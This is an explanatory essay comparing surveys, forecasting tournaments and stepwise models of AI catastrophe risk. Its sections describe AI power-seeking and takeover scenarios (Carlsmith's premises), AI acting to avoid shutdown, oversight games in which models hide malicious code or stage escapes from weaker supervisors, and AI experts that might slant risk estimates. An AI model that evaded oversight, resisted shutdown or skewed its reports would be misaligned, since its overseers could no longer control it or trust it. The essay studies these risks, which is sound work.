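The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It got 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake.

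One question asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question and found that 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median had been 5% in the 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The rise from 5% to 10% may overstate how much opinion changed, because people tend to give round numbers, and a median can jump from one to the next when only a few respondents change their minds.

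Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* blames misunderstandings for the method's poor reputation. With a 10% response rate, the data cannot show whether the survey was biased. If half of those who replied gave at least a 10% chance, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5% to about 95%, depending on what the other 90% think. Neither extreme is believable, but nobody can calculate how far the true share is from the 51% found among respondents. The bias could go in either direction. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it used.

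The survey's estimates of timing depended heavily on how the question was worded. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked by what year every occupation could be automated, respondents answered 2098. A machine that can do every task can do all the tasks in any occupation, so the two dates should be close. AI Impacts does not know why they are 56 years apart.

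The wording of a question can affect estimates even more. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey of 912 college graduates, whose median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. This looks like the anchoring effect that Tversky and Kahneman found with a wheel of fortune. AI researchers have thought about the question more than the average graduate, so their answers might move less, but most surveys ask them for percentages too.

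Smaller polls have produced similar disagreement. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher. A Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers about extinction, or a comparable loss of control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk between 60% and 80%, some researchers called it low, and others said too little is known to estimate it. A median would exclude this last group because they gave no number.

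### A Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to forecast its severity over the next five years.

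The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of at least 10% of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. When the experts assumed sensible, cost-effective precautions, their average for that risk fell to 12%. Only five risks stayed above 10%, but none fell below 5%.

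"Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, so these numbers are less alarming than they seem beside the survey's, even though they cover only five years. The average also combines answers from experts who may have been picturing different events, such as an engineered pandemic and a financial crash.

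It is tempting to add the risks up. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way, because they did not ask for the combined probability and the catastrophes probably share causes. If they share nearly all of them, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be little higher than that of the most likely one, 21.5%. Shared causes made a pair of reactor pumps more likely to fail together than simple multiplication suggested, but here they make the total lower.

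The panel may also have been unusually worried. Some members nominated themselves, and of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, only 163 took part. Experts rated only the risks they specialised in, which may be the ones that concern them most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge all this and add that their experts are specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accuracy. The study had no equivalent of Cooke's seed questions, so we can't tell which panel members were well calibrated.

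### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to recruit people who did have such a record. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters. The superforecasters had been selected for their excellent records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on politics and economics. Over four stages, participants made forecasts and then refined them in teams, and they could win prizes for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

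Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median answers on AI:

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

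Estimates varied widely around the median within each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

In the teams' written reasons, sceptics argued that AI progress might need new breakthroughs, that people would defend themselves, and that millions of people live in places so remote that an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. More worried members replied that an AI might act first to avoid being shut down, that people would give AI control of critical systems because it was efficient, and that a hostile system might need to succeed only once. The argument about remote places helps explain why both groups thought extinction much less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity.

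#### Grading forecasts that nobody can check

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to check the forecasts, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave their own forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, with closer predictions earning higher scores. The idea is that if careful work leads everyone towards the truth, the best way to predict a careful group's forecasts is to do the same work. In earlier tests, on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, the method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

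The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts were less worried about AI. In the top fifth by reciprocal score, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts. But this fifth contained only 16 superforecasters and five AI experts. The superforecasters also scored better only because they were better at predicting one another; both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts for years, so a high score may show only that they know their colleagues' opinions.

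Narayanan and Kapoor point out another weakness in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Now that the medians are public, anyone scored this way in future can do well by slightly adjusting the published figure, so the estimates could converge without anyone having learned anything.

#### How little opinions moved

The organisers hoped that months of argument would bring the two sides closer. Hardly anyone changed their mind, even among the most active participants, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to basic differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

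This result is discouraging for anyone who hoped that better discussion would improve the estimates. Two engineers who disagree about whether the generators stand below sea level can go and look. The tournament's participants had mostly read the same evidence and still disagreed by a factor of eight on the probability of extinction, which suggests that their answers depended mostly on judgement.

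Superforecasters and experts agreed much more about what to do. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons first and AI second for a $50 billion budget starting from nothing.

### What has happened since 2022

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did, and the biggest surprises concerned AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening that soon, and experts 8.6%. Language models also scored far higher than most participants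 had expected on three standard tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across these four outcomes, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. Both groups expected too much progress on clean energy, but the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Superforecasters seem to have expected less change than experts did in both clean energy and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI.

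More recent forecasts have also tended to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. AI systems had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

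AI Impacts' respondents made one of the largest errors. In the December 2024 survey, researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026, and that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The same researchers gave a median probability of 10% for extinction or something similar.

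Test scores, mathematics and revenue all depend on how fast AI improves, so a forecaster who misjudged that would be wrong about all three. The misses therefore do not all count as separate evidence. Todd found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP and employment yet. The record shows one big mistake about how fast AI's abilities would improve, and no general tendency to underestimate everything connected with AI.

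### What errors about progress imply for catastrophe

People who underestimated AI's progress may also have underestimated its dangers. The tournament allows a rough check, because the organisers later asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among AI experts, it rose from 2% to 6%.

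So a superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 should, by the group's own answers, raise the estimate about fourfold. That is a large correction, but it would leave superforecasters at a sixth of the experts' figure. Most of the gap must come from something other than the speed of progress, such as how hard powerful AI would be to control or how well people would defend themselves. Test scores say little about either. (The correction might need to be larger if AGI arrives well before 2070, since society would have less time to prepare.)

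For near dates, the speed of progress matters more. In 2022 the superforecasters' median chance of extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. The formula for argument failure shows how much confidence that required. Suppose there was a 5% chance that their picture of AI progress was badly wrong. For the overall risk to stay at one in a million, the chance of extinction by 2030 in that case would have to be no more than

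0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002

or 1 in 50,000. Perhaps it was, but the superforecasters would have needed a strong argument about a world they did not expect to see. In 2022 they gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed, while the experts gave 9%.

Newer estimates fit this pattern. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed superforecasters and experts on the chance of AI killing at least 10% of humanity, according to a Bloomberg article summarised by Insider.gr. The superforecasters' median was 0.1% by 2030, ten times the tournament's figure, although half the time between the tournament and 2030 had already passed. Their median for 2100 was 2.4%, close to the earlier 2.13%. The experts' median for 2100 was 5%, down from 12%. The participants were different, so the comparison is loose, but four years of unexpectedly fast progress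 seem to have changed the superforecasters' view of when a catastrophe might come more than their view of whether it will. Both groups' estimates roughly doubled when participants assumed rapid progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions with their estimates of the long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero. The accuracy scores covered subjects from bioweapons to hydrogen prices, so the result does not rule out a connection between foreseeing AI progress and judging AI risk well. But nobody can yet use the tournament's results to identify the people whose estimates of catastrophe deserve the most trust.

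### How to grade a probability

Forecasting tournaments usually grade answers with one of two formulas. Let r be the probability a forecaster gives, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is

(r − o)²

and lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so a perfect score is 0 and worse scores are more negative. For the Mathematical Olympiad, a forecaster who said 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and a logarithmic score of −3.8. One who said 8.6% gets 0.84 and −2.5, which is bad but better.

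Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect the best score when they report what they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. A forecaster who believes the probability is p but reports r expects a score of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The forecaster can change only the last term, and it is smallest when r equals p.

The Brier and logarithmic scores treat very small probabilities differently. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it one in a million. If it happens, their Brier scores are 0.98 and almost exactly 1, so the second forecaster is penalized only slightly more despite being far more confident that it wouldn't happen. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −13.8, a much bigger difference, and a forecast of 0% would score minus infinity. If the event does not happen, the forecaster who said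 1% is penalized only 0.0001 on the Brier score and 0.01 on the logarithmic score, so exaggerating a small risk adds little penalty under either formula.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor use this to argue that a track record cannot show whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but, out of caution, never goes below 1%, and so reports a one in a million risk as 1 in 100. The argument depends on how many forecasts it would take before the accurate forecaster had a 95% chance of the better average score.

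By their estimate it would take about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. Let ε be the cautious forecaster's minimum, 0.01. Only a fraction ε of the questions have a true probability below the minimum, and on those the expected loss is also roughly proportional to ε, so the average scores differ by something like ε². Luck shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, which means that the number needed grows as 1/ε⁴, or 10⁸. (This leaves out constant factors, and including them raises the answer to about two billion.)

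These numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different sets of questions, so most of the luck comes from who gets the easier ones. In a tournament, everyone answers the same questions, and most of that luck cancels out.

To see how much this helps, take a single shared question with true probability p. If p is at least ε, both forecasters give the same answer and score the same. If p is below ε, there are two possible results under the logarithmic score:

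- The event does not happen, and the accurate forecaster scores better by about ε − p.
- The event happens, and the accurate forecaster scores worse by ln(ε/p).

Weighting these by their probabilities and averaging over every p between 0 and 1 gives the accurate forecaster's expected lead per question:

∫₀^ε [(ε − p) − p ln(ε/p)] dp = ε²/2 − ε²/4 = ε²/4

Nearly all the luck comes from the rare events that do happen, and the variance per question is about

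∫₀^ε p ln²(ε/p) dp = ε²/4

After N questions, the expected lead is Nε²/4, and its standard deviation, the typical size of the luck, is √N × ε/2. For a 95% chance of being ahead, the lead has to be z = 1.645 standard deviations:

Nε²/4 = z × √N × ε/2

N = 4z²/ε² ≈ 108,000

The same steps for the Brier score give 3z²/ε², or about 81,000 questions. Both estimates are rough, because the result depends on only about five rare events that happen among all those questions. Roughly 100,000 shared questions are enough, which is a thousand times fewer than Narayanan and Kapoor's figure but still impractical. The whole tournament had 172 questions, and someone answering ten a day would need about 30 years to answer 100,000.

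AI could eventually change this. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions, and a machine could answer 100,000 of them quickly. Somebody would still have to write that many good questions and wait to learn the outcomes.

A much shorter test is to look only at the cautious forecaster's 1% predictions and count how many come true. This leaves out the 99% of questions in the example that both forecasters answer the same way, which can't help tell them apart. About 0.5% of the 1% predictions in the example would come true, and the same calculation shows that about 1,100 of them would be enough to reveal the exaggeration. If the events really had a one-in-a-million chance, the rule of three gives about 300, because 300 predictions of 1% without a single event would be unlikely if the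 forecasts were accurate.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an ordinary track record is almost no help in detecting whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks, but they go too far in calling the exaggeration "empirically undetectable". A forecasting tournament on several hundred unlikely events could detect it. It could not show whether a forecaster who judges rare floods and coups correctly is also right about AI, which depends on the rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

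### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor see the lack of a reference class for AI extinction as a matter of degree. Past tosses are an excellent guide to a coin's odds. An insurer's estimate of the risk of a car accident might change by 20% depending on which drivers it uses for comparison. No country had ever left the euro, so Philip Tetlock suggested comparing an exit with failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. They think AI extinction is much further from any precedent than a euro exit is. An excellent record on elections would not make anyone believe a forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

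They also say that no theory can replace the missing record. They contrast this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes can give an exact two-thirds chance of catching a thief because he has worked out that the thief is searching a fixed set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel. With AI, the unknowns are future technology and how governments will respond, and existing models of these rest on much weaker assumptions. Some researchers have tried to model the risk anyway, by breaking it into steps. The tournament's participants did not use quantitative models to judge how likely a powerful AI would be to cause a disaster.

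Without a record or a theory to go on, people's estimates depend heavily on what they already believed, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the people who give estimates started out worried. Many researchers go into AI because they believe it can transform the world, a belief that easily leads to thinking AI could destroy it. The forecasting community also overlaps with effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. These are plausible sources of bias, but nobody has measured how large they are. Selection may also lower the estimates, since people who think AI is very dangerous may refuse to build it and so be missing from surveys of AI developers.

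They suggest that scoring rules also push estimates up. A forecaster who is unsure of a risk loses little by overestimating it and a lot by underestimating it, so a high number is the safer choice. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million. Under a proper scoring rule, reporting the average, about 1%, gives the best expected score. That is close to the top of the range, but it is also the correct probability for someone with those beliefs, so the effect is less of a bias than it sounds. For the same reason, a small chance that an argument is flawed can outweigh the risk the argument calculates.

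Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and it cannot give one if the forecaster has none. Their example is a ban on the free release of AI models, which would burden companies and researchers in order to reduce a risk that reasonable people doubt. Officials may also misunderstand the numbers. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described a 15% chance of AI doom as an optimistic view. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply average researchers' guesses, and should choose policies that would be worth having even if the risk is negligible.

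### Unique events and errors in both directions

A common reply is that it makes sense to give a probability to an event that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly accept this, citing Scott Alexander's defence of it. Every election and war is unique in some way, but when there are enough forecasts to check, good forecasters' probabilities match how often such events happen. A missing reference class therefore does not make a probability meaningless.

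Tournaments can show how informative a forecast is only for the kinds of question they include. Alexander thinks researchers should next learn how fast AI forecasters lose skill as questions become less like the usual ones. This is also unknown for human forecasters. If skill declined gradually, someone could try to estimate how much remains for questions about human extinction from AI. Nobody has done this, so a good record on ordinary questions is at best weak evidence of skill at forecasting such an extinction.

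Another reply is that unreliable estimates can be too low as well as too high. Narayanan and Kapoor admit this in a footnote but set it aside because the people demanding restrictions rely on high estimates and therefore have to defend them. But their essay also says that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader asked in the comments how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. The objection is fair, because claiming that a policy raises a risk requires some idea of how large the risk is with and without the policy, and that comparison lacks a reference class too.

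The record since 2022 also makes it harder to assume that forecasters' estimates are mostly too high. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that superforecasters' estimates deserved the most weight, if any did, because past research had found them more accurate than subject experts. On the tournament's resolved questions, the two groups were equally accurate overall, and the experts were more accurate on AI. The essay also recommended that forecasters predict AI milestones such as test scores instead of extinction, because this was more achievable. When forecasters did so, most predicted much slower progress than occurred.

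That still supports forecasting milestones, because people could see the mistake within a few years and some corrected it. Todd attributes his own misses partly to assuming that progress would slow towards its pre-2024 pace, and says his forecasts improved once he dropped that assumption at the end of 2025. Forecasters who estimate the chance of extinction by 2100 can't learn from their errors this way, and if their estimate is too low, nobody may be left to correct it.

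## Attempts to calculate the risk from advanced AI

Because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, some researchers have tried to estimate the risk by breaking a catastrophe into steps and giving each step a probability, much as engineers do for reactors with fault trees and event trees. In the best-known early example, from 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power away from humanity by 2070.

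Carlsmith's argument has six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

- By 2070 it will be possible to build AI systems that can plan and that outperform the best people at important tasks (65%).
- People will have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
- Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive (40%).
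- Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do great damage (65%).
- This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it ruins humanity's long-term prospects (95%).

The chance that all six are true is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or 5%. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to about 10%, but Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, could find no published account of which premises had changed. That is a pity, because the main attraction of such a calculation is that readers can change one step and see what happens. Someone who thinks that recent AI progress has settled the first premise can replace 65% with 100%, for example, and the answer rises to about 8%.

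Multiplying steps lowers the answer quickly. A person who gives each of the six premises a 90% chance, which sounds like near agreement with the whole argument, gets

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

or 53%. Ten steps at 90% would give 35%. The number of steps is up to the author, and nothing about the world changes when someone splits one step into two. To keep the answer the same, the two halves of a 90% step would need probabilities of about 95% each, and people may not make that adjustment when they judge each step separately.

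They also have to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose there is an even chance that the world will turn out to be careless about AI or careful. In a careless world each of six steps has a 90% chance, and in a careful world each has a 30% chance. Before anything has happened, every step therefore looks 60% likely, and multiplying six 60% chances gives about 5%. The correct answer is

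½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.27

or 27%. If the first step happens, that is evidence of a careless world, and the chance of the second rises from 60% to 75%. The steps share a cause, as the reactor pumps did, and ignoring it makes the calculated risk more than five times too low.

Carlsmith's calculation also covers only one route to disaster. It excludes, for example, a terrorist using an obedient AI to design a virus. If all six probabilities were right, 5% would therefore be a lower limit on the total risk from AI.

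### When each step is very uncertain

Bates adapted Carlsmith's steps into a survey and posted it in online communities interested in AI risk. The 42 people who answered assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist and estimated the chance that it would escape control and cause a catastrophe. Their average answers were much higher than Carlsmith's at most steps:

| Step | Carlsmith | Bates's survey |
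|---|---|---|
| The technology exists | 65% | assumed |
| Strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 97.2% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | not included | 62.5% |
| It gets the opportunity to do great damage | 65% | 85.1% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 87.2% |
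| All of the steps | 5% | 18.7% |

The 62.5% step is an example of an omitted path. Bates wanted to estimate the risk from AI that escapes control, so the calculation leaves out cases where somebody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task. By the respondents' averages, this step excludes 27% of the total probability. Some of those attempts would presumably fail, but counting them all as safe outcomes would be a mistake.

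Bates mainly argues that averages hide how much people disagree. To show this, Bates had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the answers and repeat the process 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. A single low answer makes the product low even when the other answers are high. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves that result unchanged. Bates used the geometric mean of the results, 1.6%, as the best estimate of the risk.

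The 1.6% is too low to use as the overall probability. If 1,000 planets were developing AGI, and half faced a 0.1% risk and half faced 30%, about 150 would have a catastrophe. If nobody knew which planets were which, the right probability for someone on one of them would be 15%, the ordinary average. With the geometric mean, 1.7%, we would expect only 17 catastrophes. In Bates's simulation, the ordinary average should be close to 18.7%, since the computer picks the answers for different steps independently.

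Even 18.7% may be too low as a summary of what the respondents believed. If people who think AI will be hard to make safe also tend to think it will be hard to stop, combining different people's answers lowers the average. When Bates asked respondents directly for the overall probability, their answers averaged 23.2%.

Bates is right that the spread matters for deciding what to study. If the true risk is probably either very low or very high, it is more useful to find out which than to refine the average. But the share of the 42 volunteers who gave a low estimate is not the probability that the risk is low. Bates also had to replace answers of 0% with 1%, and a different replacement would have changed the geometric mean.

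### Tegmark's Compton constant

*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (The Guardian, May 2025) reported a much higher figure. The physicist Max Tegmark said he had done calculations like those made before the first atomic bomb test and found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He wanted companies to calculate what he called the Compton constant, the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence, an AI superior to humans in every respect. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said. He argued that if several companies agreed on a number, governments would find the political will for international safety rules.

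The Guardian linked this proposal to *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), a paper by Tegmark and three of his students that studied whether a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. The researchers had language models play four games in which one side, the Houdini, tries to get away with something and the other, the Guard, tries to stop it. In one game, the Houdini hides malicious code in a program that the Guard inspects. In another, the two play out a story about an AI trying to escape from a company, and a third AI decides what happens.

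They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If G and H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini, then

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins 1 game in 11. Engels and colleagues plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, taken from a public leaderboard, and fitted lines to the data. They then considered a chain of supervision, in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes trusted and checks the next. Control holds only if every check succeeds, so multiplying the chances of success at each check gives the chance of keeping control.

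For a final AI 400 points above the first supervisor in general ability, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% in a debating game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in the malicious code game and 9.4% in the escape story. A judge who guesses in the debating game is right half the time, so that result is less reassuring than it looks.

The main text of the paper reports failure rates of about 90% in the code and escape games, but it does not give a 90% chance of losing control. Treating those rates as the probability of losing control of a real superintelligence requires assuming that the games resemble real supervision, that the fitted lines continue for AI systems far stronger than any that played, and that the gap in ability is about 400 points, since a larger gap gives a worse result. It also requires assuming that developers have no other way of keeping control and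 that one failure is enough to lose it for good.

Engels and colleagues are more cautious than the newspaper figure suggests. They acknowledge that pretending to escape is very different from escaping, and that in reality the checks might not be independent. They offer their formula as a way to estimate the Compton constant after testing in more realistic settings. They also give Compton's limit as 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the figure Pearl Buck reported. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reported the 90% figure without mentioning the games.

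The paper also calculates how a modest risk accumulates if people have to win this contest repeatedly. With a 10% chance of losing control at each attempt and one attempt a year, the chance of still being in control after t years is 0.9ᵗ, which falls below a half after about six and a half years. A probability of losing control therefore means little without a stated number of attempts or period.

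Tegmark's comparison with the bomb is weak because no known law limits how well an AI can deceive its supervisor, so a company can't make the kind of calculation that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller made. They could assume an implausibly high rate of fusion and still show from physical law that the reaction would die out.

### From a hacking test to a sum in dollars

The most detailed recent calculations concern AI that helps criminals break into computers. This is easier to study than loss of control because cyberattacks happen all the time. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method that they developed at the research organisation SaferAI. They choose a type of attacker, target and attack, break the attack into steps and estimate the damage it causes without AI. They then estimate how far AI changes each part:

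expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

This example uses invented figures to show how the calculation works. Suppose an attack on a company's files has three steps. Without AI, criminals have a 25% chance of getting into the network, a 40% chance of then spreading through it and a 50% chance of then locking the files. Multiplying these gives a 5% chance of success. With AI, the first two chances rise to 30% and 50%, which makes the chance of success 7.5%.

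| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7.5% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $297 million |

No row above the total rises by more than half, yet the damage almost triples.

The figures with AI depend on how capable the AI is. SaferAI measures this with Cybench and BountyBench, two collections of hacking tasks. Its researchers ask experts how likely a particular attacker would be to complete a particular step with help from an AI that can solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts give a best guess and a range for each quantity, following a version of the IDEA protocol. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws a value from each range and multiplies the values, producing a spread of possible damage instead of a single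 figure.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. In seven of them, the best AI systems of the time raised the expected damage compared with no AI. Assuming an AI that could reliably solve every task in both collections raised it significantly further. The source of the increase varied by attack and could be more attackers, more attempts, a higher success rate or greater damage.

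They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at present. Errors in the four factors can compound. If each estimate is typically off by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of four. If the experts make the same mistake in all four, the product is off by a factor of 16. The ratio between the two columns is often more reliable than either total. For example, if there are really 200 criminal groups without AI and 240 with it, both totals double, but AI still almost triples the damage.

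The tests also limit the risk model, because an AI that can solve every task in Cybench and BountyBench can't score any higher, even if it gets better at real attacks. The model's estimates then wouldn't reflect further progress until someone added harder tasks and asked the experts again.

SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* drew a more basic objection from a reader, who suspected that experts would give better estimates if someone simply described the AI to them and asked for the yearly damage. The suspicion is reasonable, since Wright's experiments found that combining simple judgements gave no better calibration than asking for the overall probability. SaferAI does not expect its first numbers to be right, and compares its models with WASH-1400, the reactor study whose first estimates needed years of correction.

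### Language models as simulated experts

Few people understand both cyberattacks and advanced AI, and covering nine kinds of attack requires many estimates. Murray and colleagues recruited nine human experts to estimate the effect of AI on one kind of attack. They also had language models play experts with different backgrounds and produce estimates for all nine kinds of attack. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

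For the attack that both groups estimated, the simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts. The two groups agreed less about quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts often predicted a much smaller effect from AI. The simulated experts also estimated a lower total risk, and the gap widened as the assumed AI became more capable. They were more certain of their answers than the humans were, especially about the most capable AI, which is worrying because that is where there is the least evidence. The human experts' estimates of how much AI would help attackers varied more as the tasks got harder.

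Agreement between the two groups would not have shown that either was right, because nobody knows the correct answers. A panel of simulated experts may also be less varied than it appears. If every member is the same language model with a different job description, they all have the same training data and probably make many of the same mistakes.

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper based on a workshop with 22 specialists, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that simulated experts are built on the same kind of technology whose danger they are estimating. A more capable AI might recognise that people are using its answers to decide whether to restrict AI, and might slant them. Nobody has shown that this happens in risk models, but the possibility is a reason to test simulated experts on questions with known answers, as Cooke tests human experts, and to retest them with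 each new generation of AI.

### Steps that depend on each other

SaferAI's calculation has the same difficulty with shared causes as Carlsmith's. An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. According to the workshop paper, most current risk models treat such abilities as independent, which is rarely justified. Accounting for the connections takes a lot of work, though, because five quantities have 10 possible pairs and ten have 45.

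A Bayesian network is a way to include the connections. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each item has a table of probabilities that depends on the items pointing to it. To take invented figures, suppose there is a 40% chance that a new AI can write working malicious software. If it can, there is an 85% chance that it can also hide the software from defenders. If it can't, the chance is 10%. The overall chance that it can hide such software is

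0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.40

If an analyst treats the abilities to write and to hide malicious software as independent, the chance that the AI has both is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The network gives 0.4 × 0.85, or 34%. The analyst can also use the network to update an estimate when new evidence arrives. If testers find that the AI can hide malicious software, the chance that it can also write such software rises from 40% to 0.34 ÷ 0.40, or 85%.

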